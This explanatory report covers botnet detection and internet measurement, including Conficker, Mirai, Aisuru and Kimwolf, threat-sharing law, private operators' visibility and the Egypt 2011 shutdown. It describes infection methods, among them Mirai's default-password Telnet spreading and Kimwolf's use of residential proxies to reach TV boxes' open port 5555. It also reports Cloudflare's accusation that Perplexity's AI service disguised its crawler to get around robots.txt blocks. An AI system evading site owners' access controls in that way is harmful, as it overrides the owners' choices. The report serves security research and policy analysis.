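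Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten re-examined the sinkhole's records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). Six years on, nearly a million machines still had Conficker. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect from them. Differences between countries in technical development and use of unlicensed software explained much more. Some providers may have decided that a botnet without a working operator wasn't worth calling customers about.

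Warnings seem to work better when they reach people who run servers. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues warned a randomly chosen half of the operators whose servers were still vulnerable. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), they report that 39.5% of the warned group had patched within about a week, compared with 26.8% of those they had not yet contacted. The warning clearly helped, but most recipients had still not patched by then. Because the flaw was famous and the recipients were professional administrators, the result probably overstates what a routine notice to a household would achieve.

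Shadowserver's free service depends on a small number of donors. The network equipment maker Cisco housed its servers and supplied most of its money for about 15 years, then told it in early 2020 that this support would end. Shadowserver had until late May to move its data centre and appealed for about $400,000 within weeks. Security companies and other donors contributed, and the reports continued.

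Since October 2022, Shadowserver's main source of money has been the Shadowserver Alliance, a group of paying partners, and in July 2026 it was still looking for more partners. Governments also fund some projects, as the British Foreign Office did with more detailed reporting for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Alliance partners can influence Shadowserver's operations and help decide which threats it tackles next. This is a reasonable thing to offer donors, but a threat that no partner cares about may have to wait.

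### The law behind the sharing

A company that gives its records to a competitor or a government risks lawsuits from customers and accusations of collusion. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they choose to share signs of an attack with the government or with one another. It also exempts the information they share from public-records requests.

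The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Companies could still share information lawfully, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* points out, but without the Act's protections. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again on 30 January 2026 and renewed it on 3 February, this time retroactively to the first expiry. In September, a stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run until 2035. In early December, Congress had not agreed on a funding measure to follow the stopgap, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

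The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants to add a ban on government pressure on social media companies. The practical harm so far is hard to judge. Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might be putting off newcomers (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes a security company executive who says that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the first lapse. Both accounts are impressions, and Daniel's members had already committed to sharing. Another lapse may do more harm to newer schemes. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity,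 depends on the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

The European Union relies much more on compulsion. Under its NIS2 directive, larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health must send their national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that. The Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of similar duties for makers of software and connected devices, who must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. These laws require a victim to report only what it has noticed, so they don't help with intrusions it hasn't found, where a sinkhole is most useful.

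### When the government wants silence

National CERTs are good at reaching victims because they belong to the state or work closely with it, so they can call a ministry or a power company and expect an answer. This closeness also makes them a poor channel for warnings that would embarrass their government. A director whose budget and appointment come from a ministry has little reason to announce that the ministry is running an attack, and secrecy law may forbid it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns the public about attacks, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

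A government can have a reason to keep a software flaw secret even when it isn't the attacker, because a public warning about a flaw its agencies are still using deprives them of a source of intelligence. WannaCry, for example, used code that the US National Security Agency had developed for its own intrusions. The agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years before Microsoft patched it in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code a month later.

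The EU's NIS2 directive allows such silence in some cases. It does not require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm a member state's essential security interests, and it does not apply to public bodies that work mainly in defence or national security. Warnings also lost a route in both directions when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Daniel told Roll Call that the US government's cybersecurity agency has been sending fewer alerts too, because of cuts in staff and money.

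The best protection is for several independent parties to hold the same evidence. China kept the data from its .cn sinkhole, but Chinese machines infected with Conficker also tried .com and .org names, so the Working Group should still have recorded many of them. Shadowserver reports directly to any network owner who signs up, whether or not the national CERT passes anything on. Neither arrangement guarantees publication, since network owners may have their own reasons to keep quiet. A proposed exchange for alerts about AI agents would have the same problem if only governments received the alerts.

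## Mirai and the attack on Dyn, 2016

From August 2016, a worm called Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers and joined them into a botnet for DDoS attacks. On 21 October, a botnet built from its code flooded Dyn, a company that ran DNS servers for other businesses. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites became hard to reach for several hours. A network telescope could count the infected devices, but it couldn't show what they were, who controlled them or whom they attacked. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues answered most of these questions by combining seven months of records from many vantage points.

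### How Mirai spread

Many of these devices left the factory with a standard password that their owners never changed. Mirai exploited this in five steps:

1. An infected device sent probes to random IPv4 addresses on ports 23 and 2323, which Telnet uses. It skipped about 340 million addresses on a built-in list, including some of the US Department of Defense's.
2. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62.
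3. If a pair worked, Mirai sent the device's address and login to a report server.
4. A separate program, the loader, logged in, worked out what kind of system the device ran and installed the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name and shut down rival malware. It then started scanning and waited for the command server to name a target.

If Mirai picked every login on its list equally often, a device using one of them had about a one in six chance of infection at each attempt. Restarting the device removed Mirai, which existed only in memory, but didn't change the password.

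### What each record added

| Record | What the researchers had | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Network telescope | Traffic to 4.7 million unused addresses run by Merit | How many devices were infected each hour, and in which networks and countries |
| Internet-wide scans | 136 scans by Censys | The types and makers of infected devices |
| Honeypots | 434 program files that attackers installed on decoys | The code of the versions in circulation from November |
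| Malware repository | 594 files from VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files | Early versions, from before the honeypots were running |
| Active and passive DNS | About 500 million records a day, from the researchers' own lookups and a large US internet provider | Which command servers belonged together, and a rough idea of each botnet's size |
| Attack commands | 64,000 commands sent to a fake bot run by Akamai, a company that protects websites | The targets, times and methods of attacks |
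| Victims' logs | Addresses that had attacked Dyn and the site KrebsOnSecurity | A check that the devices doing the scanning also did the attacking |

By combining the records, Antonakakis and colleagues could tell which botnet had carried out which attack. They first extracted 67 domain names of command servers from the program files. They looked up the addresses those names had led to, then the other names that had led to the same addresses, and so on, until they had 33 groups that shared no servers. Each group probably had its own operator, though the researchers could not prove it. They then matched the groups to the recorded commands.

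Some of these records were much weaker than others. Mirai closed several of the services that scanners rely on, so only 31.5% of the replies Censys collected revealed a device's type or maker. The estimates of each botnet's size came from lookups at a single American provider, although Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices.

The DNS records might also have given early warning. They contained a lookup on 1 August 2016 of a domain used by the botnet that attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, almost three months before that botnet's first recorded attack. The researchers suggest that defenders could use such lookups to prevent attacks. But 1 August was the first day of the DNS data, and at least 17% of Mirai's domains had expired and been bought again before the botnets used them. Some early lookups may therefore have come from visitors to an older, harmless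 site.

### The mark in Mirai's probes

The telescope received about 1.1 million packets a minute. To count the devices Mirai had infected, the researchers had to separate its probes from the other traffic, and a shortcut in Mirai's code made this easy.

TCP, the protocol behind most connections, numbers the data it carries so that the receiver can put it in order. The first packet of a connection contains a 32-bit starting value called the sequence number, which is normally random. Mirai set it to the destination's IPv4 address, which is also 32 bits long. A machine that answers must return the sequence number plus one, so Mirai could recognise answers to its own probes by comparing the returned number with the sender's address, without storing a list of the probes it had sent.

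An ordinary packet has a one in 2^32 chance of matching by accident. At the telescope's rate of traffic, the average time between accidental matches would be

2^32 / 1,100,000 ≈ 3,900 minutes ≈ 2.7 days

Over the whole study, that makes about 86 false matches. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion matching packets, nearly a third of everything it received. Before Mirai appeared, only three addresses had sent any, and one belonged to Team Cymru, a security firm that regularly scans the internet.

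Defenders seldom find a mark this distinctive. Many attackers scan with public tools, so the quirks of those tools appear in traffic from criminals and researchers alike. Mirai's quirk came from its own code and appeared in the first packet, so a telescope that never replies could detect it. Mirai's developers could have hidden the pattern by mixing a secret value into the number, and the code would have worked just as well, but they didn't. People who later copied the code copied the mark too, though the researchers' count would have missed any variant whose developer removed it.

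The researchers also had Mirai's source code, which one of its creators published on 30 September 2016. The telescope had been recording the marked packets for two months by then, so the researchers did much of the count by searching stored data.

### From 834 devices to 600,000

On 1 August 2016 a single address at an American hosting company scanned the internet for a little over two hours. The botnet appeared about 40 minutes later, at 04:37 UTC. The telescope recorded 834 devices scanning within the first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The sudden start suggests that the operator used the earlier scan to prepare a list of devices and then infected them all at once.

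Antonakakis and colleagues put the initial doubling time at 75 minutes, about twice Code Red's. At that pace, 11,000 devices would have become 64,500 in a little over three hours, so growth must have slowed well before the end of the first day. The researchers suggest that Mirai spread relatively slowly because the devices were underpowered, guessing passwords often failed, and the loader may not have kept up.

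The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017, about 100,000 were left.

These figures count devices that were scanning at the start of each hour, at an estimated five or more probes a second. A device sending five probes a second would reach the telescope within about three minutes on average, by the formula used for Code Red. Counting every address that ever sent a marked packet would have given a total of 55.4 million, more than 90 times the peak, largely because addresses were reassigned.

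### 21 October 2016

Dyn's servers held the addresses of sites such as Twitter. When the servers stopped answering resolvers, browsers couldn't find those sites, although the sites' own machines were working normally.

Akamai's fake bot received the first command to attack Dyn at 11:07 UTC. Dyn's own analysis (2016) puts the start at about 11:10, and Red Button's *Dyn (DynDNS) DDoS Attack Analysis* (2016) dates the first alert on Dyn's status page to 11:10. Traffic rose first at Dyn's sites in Asia, South America, Eastern Europe and the western United States, then shifted abruptly to the eastern United States, where packets arrived in bursts. Engineers filtered the traffic, diverted some of it to specialist cleaning services and changed their BGP announcements to spread the load across other sites. They had the first attack under control by 13:20. A second, more global attack lasted from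 15:50 to 17:00, and some effects lingered until about 20:30.

People outside Dyn could follow the disruption as it happened or soon after. The monitoring company ThousandEyes found that, at the height of the attack, queries from about 75% of its vantage points got no answer from Dyn's servers. *A quick look at the attack on Dyn* (Candela and Aben, 2016) examined the disruption with data from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host. Radware's *How Friday's Massive DDoS Attack on the U.S. Happened* points out that RIPE's public routing data also contained Dyn's route changes. None of these records could identify the attacker.

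Even Dyn overestimated the number of attacking devices at first. The day after the attack, its chief strategy officer wrote in *Dyn Statement on 10/21/2016 DDoS Attack* (York, 2016) of tens of millions of addresses associated with Mirai. Four days later the company cut its estimate to at most 100,000 attacking devices. Most of the difference came from legitimate resolvers, which resent their queries when they got no answer. These retries raised traffic to between 10 and 20 times the normal level, and because a retry looks much like an attacker's query, they also inflated the count of attackers.

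Dyn gave Antonakakis and colleagues a list of 107,464 addresses that had attacked it, and the telescope had independently recorded Mirai's marked probes from 71% of them. For two September attacks on KrebsOnSecurity, the figure was 96%. Mirai was clearly involved in the Dyn attack, but some of the unmatched addresses may have belonged to other attacking machines or to resolvers that Dyn had mistaken for attackers. The overlap is also slightly uncertain, since an address that attacked Dyn on one day might have passed to an infected device on another.

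The commands were the best clue to the motive. Every Dyn address the botnet attacked was linked to name servers for Sony's PlayStation Network. Later commands listed Dyn's and Sony's servers together, and in between the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and companies that host online games. The researchers inferred that the attacker was targeting gaming services and that Dyn's other customers were not the intended targets.

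This explanation was much more mundane than the others circulating at the time. A US presidential election was approaching, and some people feared that a state was practising for an attack on voting day, as a WIRED article quoted by Fabius Maximus (2018) recalls. In December 2020, more than three years after the researchers published the correct explanation, a person who had been a minor in 2016 pleaded guilty to taking part in the attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, court documents state that the group wanted to take the PlayStation Network offline. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

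### Who found out, and when

Other criminals may have noticed Mirai before any defender did. On 10 July 2016, somebody using the name Anna-Senpai boasted on Hackforums, a site popular with hackers, that his program was removing a rival, Qbot, from infected devices. The security firm Flashpoint later told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that it had observed a massive shift away from Qbot around that time. But the telescope first received Mirai's probes in August, although its records for the study begin on 18 July. Either an early version of Mirai without the mark or imprecise dating by Flashpoint would explain the gap.

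The first public report of Mirai appeared on 31 August, a month after the telescope recorded the outbreak. Most people heard of it only in the second half of September, when it attacked the French hosting company OVH and then KrebsOnSecurity, a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. The attack on Krebs's site peaked at 623 gigabits a second, by far the largest of the 269 it had received since 2012.

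Mirai also knocked out ProxyPipe, a San Francisco company that protects servers for the game Minecraft. Within days, its vice president, Robert Coelho, used the addresses of the attacking devices to trace the command server to a hosting company in Ukraine. He complained to that company, then to the firm protecting it from attacks, then to a series of upstream internet providers. The fifth provider, Telia, disconnected the server. Coelho says this cut the attacks to 80 gigabits a second, which ProxyPipe could handle. Anna-Senpai contacted him on 28 September to congratulate him.

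Krebs took until January 2017 to identify Anna-Senpai, and he did it mostly without network data. Anna-Senpai had listed his programming languages on Hackforums, and the list closely resembled one on the LinkedIn page of Paras Jha, a Rutgers University student who ran a small company selling DDoS protection. An email address Anna-Senpai used also belonged to a Facebook account whose owner claimed to study at Rutgers. Coelho's business partner noticed that parts of Mirai resembled code Jha had published under another name. Each clue was weak alone, but together they were convincing enough for Krebs to name Jha and his business partner, Josiah White.

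Both men pleaded guilty in December 2017, along with Dalton Norman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* credits Akamai, Google, Cloudflare, Flashpoint and several other companies with helping the investigation. An FBI agent quoted in Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet* (2017) said the three had built Mirai to corner the Minecraft market and then kept enlarging it as a challenge.

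### What the response achieved

Disconnecting a command server worked against one botnet at a time. By February 2017 Akamai's fake bot had received attack commands from 484 server addresses, and the operators moved to new ones easily because most versions of the malware found their server through a domain name.

Mirai's creators also complained to hosting companies. In August and September 2016, Anna-Senpai reported Qbot's command servers to the companies hosting them, to get more devices for himself. Mirai attacked companies that didn't act quickly. Francisco Dias, who owned the hosting company Frantech, removed a Qbot server only after such an attack had knocked his business offline. The complaint was accurate, and a company that received one like it could not easily have told whether it came from a defender or a competitor.

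Cleaning the devices was harder still. A camera's owner usually had no sign of the infection, and the manufacturer had no way to contact the owner. Restarting the camera did little good. Each of the telescope's addresses received a marked probe about every 12 minutes on average, so at a one in six chance of success, a restarted device with the same password might stay clean for little more than an hour. (Some of those probes were for other ports, so the true figure would vary by device.)

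Internet providers could do more than device owners to reduce infections. Between 21 September 2016 and the end of February 2017, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, by 90% at Vietnam's VNPT and by 80% at Claro in Brazil. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the worldwide decline. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some providers acted, though they have no direct confirmation. The evidence is clearer for Deutsche Telekom, which could automatically patch its customers' routers when the November variant caused an outage. Infections in the affected European networks had fallen back by 10 December.

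The prosecutions came too late to contain Mirai. Jha and Norman built another botnet, which infected more than 100,000 devices between December 2016 and February 2017 and earned money from fake ad clicks. Krebs named Jha midway through that period.

The release of the source code limited what detection could achieve more than anything else did. According to Techdirt, Mirai's creators published it hoping to obscure its origin. It also gave anyone with modest skills a working botnet. By mid-October two newer botnets had overtaken the original in DNS lookups, and one of them attacked Dyn three weeks after the release. The mark in their probes still identified the code, but no longer a particular group. From November to February the researchers found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords, and a version that no longer skipped the Department of Defense's addresses. Competing operators also attacked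 one another's command servers. The arrests had no effect on the copies, and botnets descended from Mirai were still launching very large attacks in 2025 and 2026.

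## Aisuru and Kimwolf: botnets seen mainly by private operators, 2025–2026

In 2025 Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, and its offshoot Kimwolf launched attacks about 50 times as large as the one on KrebsOnSecurity that made Mirai famous. University researchers had measured Mirai largely with their own telescopes, scans and honeypots, though they needed Akamai's record of the attack commands. Most of what the public knows about the two newer botnets comes from companies that carry traffic, absorb attacks or sell security data.

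### How Aisuru came to light

XLab, a research laboratory at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, first described Aisuru in August 2024, after the botnet attacked the platform distributing the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The attackers hit hundreds of servers in 13 regions and timed the attacks for peak gaming hours in each time zone, according to APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025). Aisuru infected routers, cameras and video recorders, partly by scanning for them as Mirai had. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever* (2025) reports that in April 2025 one of its operators allegedly broke into the server that distributes updates for Totolink routers. Routers installed the malware when they updated, and the botnet soon passed 100,000 devices.

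Much of this story came from an anonymous informant who wanted the botnet destroyed. XLab couldn't verify the people involved but could check some of the events. The domain that delivered the malicious script was created on 25 April and within about a month reached roughly 672,000th place in Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular domains. XLab also ran a program that imitated an infected device, much like Akamai's fake bot for Mirai, and it received the commands for a September attack of 11.5 terabits a second.

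### How Kimwolf got behind the router

Kimwolf appeared in October 2025 and mainly infected cheap Android TV boxes. Home routers normally block outside connections to these devices, so a worm like Mirai couldn't reach them. Kimwolf's operators got in through residential proxies, services that send a customer's traffic through other people's home connections so that it seems to come from a household. An app on a phone or TV box relays the traffic, often without the owner's knowledge.

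Benjamin Brundage, a student who had founded the security firm Synthient, worked out the method, which KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes:

1. The operators used IPIDEA, apparently the largest residential proxy network at the time, to send requests through a device in somebody's home.
2. Proxy companies usually refuse requests to the address ranges reserved for home networks, such as those beginning 192.168. The operators got round this with a domain name whose DNS record pointed to one of those addresses.
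3. The request therefore reached the relaying device itself or another device in the same home.
4. Many TV boxes left the factory with a maintenance tool switched on that accepted commands from anyone who connected to port 5555. The operators used it to install Kimwolf.

In February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version of Kimwolf that contained no scanning code, so a network telescope receives nothing when this version infects a device.

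Brundage found the link to IPIDEA by comparing the addresses of newly infected devices with those IPIDEA was offering for rent. By early December the two sets matched one to one. He warned 11 proxy providers on 17 December, and the method became public on 2 January 2026. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module and said it had closed the gap.

Some companies had known about Kimwolf for nearly three months by then. Lumen, an American company that runs one of the largest internet backbones, noticed it in early October and began blocking its command servers that month, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that unknown parties had disabled the botnet's domains at least three times. XLab said it published its findings because public information remained scarce.

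### Two million devices, or thirty thousand

Published estimates of the botnets' size differ widely. Lumen (2026) counted infected addresses in its annual threat report, and Akamai gave a combined estimate for both botnets. The US Justice Department gave an estimate for Kimwolf alone in a statement that Alaska Native News reprinted as *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026).

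| Botnet | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aisuru | About 300,000 devices (XLab) | A screenshot of the control panel, leaked by the operators' enemies, and unnamed sources |
| Aisuru | 31,549 addresses on an average day; 2,948,616 over 2025 (Lumen) | Traffic on Lumen's backbone |
| Kimwolf | About 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025 (Security Affairs) | Lumen's monitoring |
| Kimwolf | Over 1.8 million devices in December 2025 (XLab) | A sinkhole |
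| Kimwolf | Over 2 million devices around the new year (KrebsOnSecurity) | Synthient's tracking of infected proxy addresses |
| Kimwolf | Over 1 million devices (Alaska Native News) | US court documents |
| Both | 1 to 4 million devices (Akamai) | Not explained in detail |

XLab obtained its figure by taking over one of Kimwolf's command domains. It recorded 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on the 4th and 1.5 million on the 5th, but only 2.7 million distinct addresses across the three days. The count peaked on 4 December partly because somebody had disabled other command domains, and devices that lost their usual server tried XLab's instead. Kimwolf's operators then replaced their domains, and XLab's count dropped to about 200,000 a day, although there is no evidence that the other devices had been cleaned. XLab treats 1.8 million as a minimum because it controlled only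 some of the servers and many TV boxes are switched off at night. However, a device whose address is reassigned could be counted more than once, even within a day.

Synthient's figure covers a week, which gives providers more time to reassign addresses. Synthient also names Vietnam among the countries with the most infections, but XLab's top 15 omits it. XLab's server may have received connections from only certain versions of the malware, but an outsider would need both sets of addresses to check.

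Lumen's total for the year is 93 times its daily average for Aisuru, partly because addresses were reassigned and some devices were infected for only part of the year. The daily figure is probably also low because Lumen can record an infected device only when relevant traffic crosses its network. Lumen claims visibility into 99% of public IPv4 addresses, but that is a much weaker claim than seeing 99% of their traffic. It lists Aisuru's proxy devices separately, at 129,487 addresses a day.

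### Record attacks and who launched them

In May 2025 KrebsOnSecurity was hit by an attack of 6.35 terabits a second, ten times the size of Mirai's, as measured by Google, which protects the site. On 6 October Aisuru's operators sent 29.6 terabits a second at a server built to measure such attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that the company automatically blocked an attack of 29.7 terabits a second, which it dates to 31 October. On 9 December a cloud company that XLab doesn't name recorded an attack of nearly 30 terabits a second. The company and XLab compared data and concluded that Kimwolf had taken part. The highest figure is 31.4 terabits a second. The Daily Perspective's *US seizes command centres for four massive botnets controlling 3 million devices* (2026) dates that attack to November 2025, but its source for the date is unclear.

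An operator measures only the traffic that reaches it. Robert Coelho, whose company traced a Mirai server in 2016, thinks a 15-terabit attack on the Minecraft protection service TCPShield was only part of what the botnet sent, because networks along the way couldn't carry the rest.

The size of these floods also provides a rough check on who launched them. If 300,000 Aisuru devices alone had produced 29.6 terabits a second, each would have needed to send about 99 megabits a second, which is a lot for an old camera on a home connection. Adding Lumen's mid-October figure for Kimwolf brings the total to 1.1 million devices and lowers the average to about 27 megabits a second. This fits XLab's suspicion that Kimwolf joined or even led some attacks that Cloudflare had attributed to Aisuru. KrebsOnSecurity acknowledges that it probably made the same mistake.

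XLab's report argues that one group ran both botnets, although KrebsOnSecurity took it to mean that different groups did. XLab found programs for both botnets signed with the same unusual certificate, and a script on one server that installed both. Unit 42 also treats them as two sets of code under the same operators. Stolen or sold code could explain some of the resemblance, but it doesn't easily explain the shared servers.

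Even the number of attack commands is uncertain. XLab counted 1.7 billion from Kimwolf over about three days in November, whereas US prosecutors allege just over 25,000 in all. The two sources must be counting different things, and XLab may have counted a command once for every address it targeted.

### Seizures, an arrest and the devices left over

In August 2025 US authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a rival botnet, and seized its servers. Aisuru's operators quickly took over many of Rapper Bot's devices, which were still vulnerable.

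In January 2026, Google acted to remove the domains of IPIDEA, a residential proxy network, as Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports. Lumen, Cloudflare and the proxy-tracking firm Spur helped, and Google had observed more than 550 threat groups using the network in a single week, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* (2026). On 19 March, the United States, working with Canada and Germany, seized command servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Authorities said the four botnets comprised more than three million devices in total, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026).

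Police in Ottawa arrested Jacob Butler, aged 23, on 21 May. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named him in February as the suspected operator of Kimwolf. Prosecutors say they connected him to the botnet through IP addresses, account details, payments and messages obtained from companies by legal process. He faces charges in Canada and a US charge of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The Justice Department thanked 20 private organisations for their help, including Akamai, Cloudflare, Google, Lumen, Synthient and XLab. The list includes two or three non-profits and no universities.

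These actions damaged the botnets but did not remove the conditions that had produced them. Several newer botnets copied Kimwolf's method of getting into home networks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). On 2 July, Google, the FBI and Lumen acted against another proxy network, NetNut, which had at least two million devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns that a proxy company that loses its own devices rents capacity from competitors.

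Kimwolf's operators had also prepared for seizures. From December 2025 they stored the address of their command server in a name record on the Ethereum blockchain, which no domain registry can delete but anyone can read, including defenders. Unit 42 noticed that several of the servers presented the same cryptographic key to anyone who connected, and it found 22 of them by searching for that key.

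### What a large operator can see

A company such as Cloudflare or Akamai stands between a website and its visitors, so it can read each request before passing it on, just as the website's owner can. It can also recognise the same visitor or program at thousands of unrelated websites. A website's owner sees only the visit to their own site, and a university telescope doesn't record any of these visits.

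Market shares give a rough idea of how much a few companies can see, but the figures measure different things and can't be added together. Cloudflare says it serves about 20% of all websites. In early 2025 its public resolver answered an average of 1.9 trillion name lookups a day, and Google's has more users. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 29%, 20% and 13% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Akamai long claimed to deliver between 15% and 30% of web traffic. Outsiders have no good way to check the traffic shares, because the companies hold the data they would need.

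Cloudflare publishes more data than most private operators. Its free website, Radar, has statistics on traffic, attacks, outages and popular domains. Researchers can download the data for non-commercial use, but it is aggregated, so they can't examine individual requests. They usually need a partner inside the company and a confidentiality agreement to get raw logs. The Mirai study, for example, had co-authors at Akamai, Cloudflare and Google.

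In late October 2025, one of Kimwolf's command domains reached first place in Cloudflare Radar's domain ranking, above Google. XLab took this as an early sign of an enormous botnet. But Cloudflare had chosen to count lookups rather than devices, and the operators may have inflated the count deliberately. Nearly 52% of lookups for the top malicious domains came from the United States, which had under 10% of the infected addresses in XLab's sinkhole.

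Cloudflare first hid part of the domain names, then removed them from the online list, although one was still at the top of the downloadable version when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) checked. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the attackers were also trying to overload the resolver. The removal was reasonable because browsers and security tools often treat highly ranked domains as safe, but it also removed a public trace of the botnet. Cloudflare's ranking is one of five sources for Tranco, which XLab had used to follow Aisuru. A private company's decision can therefore alter a dataset that many researchers treat as public.

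Funding for public measurement is also fragile. In March 2025 the US government terminated its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which supports internet censorship measurement among other work, and reversed the decision only after the fund sued.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity, August 2025

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine listed and prohibited all crawling in each site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may fetch. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity's service about the domains, the service still gave detailed answers about their contents.

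Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came instead from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated three to six million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, alongside 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic for its customers.

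A Perplexity spokesman dismissed the accusation as a sales pitch and said the screenshots showed no access to content. The company later argued that its software had fetched pages because a user asked about them, and that this was different from crawling the web to build an index. It also said that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity with BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with many customers, and that Perplexity sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service.

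The test with new domains is fairly good evidence that Perplexity's service, or a contractor, ignored the robots.txt files, and other people could repeat it. The argument about user requests may justify fetching a page, but not disguising the visitor. The estimate of millions of requests is much harder to judge, because Cloudflare attributed them with its own classifier and traffic data and didn't release the logs. Perplexity didn't release records that would have settled the matter either. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, since it sells protection from bots and had announced a system for charging AI crawlers a month earlier. That doesn't make its finding wrong, but Cloudflare made the accusation, enforced the penalty and was the only witness to most of the traffic.

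### The price of relying on a few companies

Large operators can act quickly on what they see. Cloudflare had stopped 2,867 Aisuru attacks in 2025 by its third-quarter report, according to TechRadar's *This DDoS group just smashed the previous record* (2025). Lumen cut off more than 550 command servers in four months, although the botnet operators initially recovered within hours. Coelho estimates that a company must spend at least a million dollars a month on network capacity alone to withstand attacks of this size, which is more than any university can spend on measurement.

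Private operators choose what to investigate and publish partly according to what they sell. Lumen's threat report also advertises its Defender products, and in NANOG's discussion *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, one network operator recommended Lumen's filtering but conceded that it wasn't free. Large operators are also convenient targets for legal pressure from states that want data or want something blocked. In January 2026, Italy's communications regulator fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for refusing to block pirate sites through its public resolver.

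Competition among private operators makes it harder for any one of them to hide or invent a botnet. XLab in China and Synthient in the United States used different methods to measure Kimwolf, and both estimated around two million devices. Brundage's work also shows that an outsider with a good idea can find something that much larger companies have missed.

When one of these companies has an outage, its customers can lose service at the same time as it loses its view of the network. On 18 November 2025 an oversized configuration file crashed Cloudflare's software and made many websites unreachable for several hours. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a huge DDoS attack, and some thought it might be Aisuru.

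## From Egypt to Iran: detecting shutdowns and observing closed national networks

On the evening of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down. Internet measurement companies soon published their data on the disconnection. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues later reconstructed the shutdown in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2011), using data already available to academic researchers. Most observatories that now watch for national shutdowns rely on the same kinds of data.

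### Egypt, January 2011

The RouteViews and RIPE RIS BGP collectors listed 2,928 Egyptian prefixes at 20:00 GMT. Fifteen disappeared at 20:24, and the total lost rose to 236 over the next two hours. The main withdrawal began at 22:12 and removed about 2,500 prefixes in 20 minutes. By 23:30 only 176 were left, or 6% of the original.

Data from CAIDA's network telescope independently confirmed the shutdown. Egyptian computers infected with Conficker were still probing random addresses, so the telescope normally received a steady stream of packets from Egypt, whose volume rose and fell each day as people switched their machines on and off. At about 22:32 the volume suddenly dropped.

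It didn't drop to zero, partly because some prefixes were still announced. Withdrawing a route also stops packets from entering a network but doesn't necessarily stop them from leaving. Conficker's first probe needs no reply, so infected machines in some unreachable networks could still send packets to the telescope. On 31 January another botnet began a coordinated scan from thousands of computers around the world, but its Egyptian machines joined only after the shutdown ended. Dainotti and colleagues infer that those machines had been unable to receive instructions.

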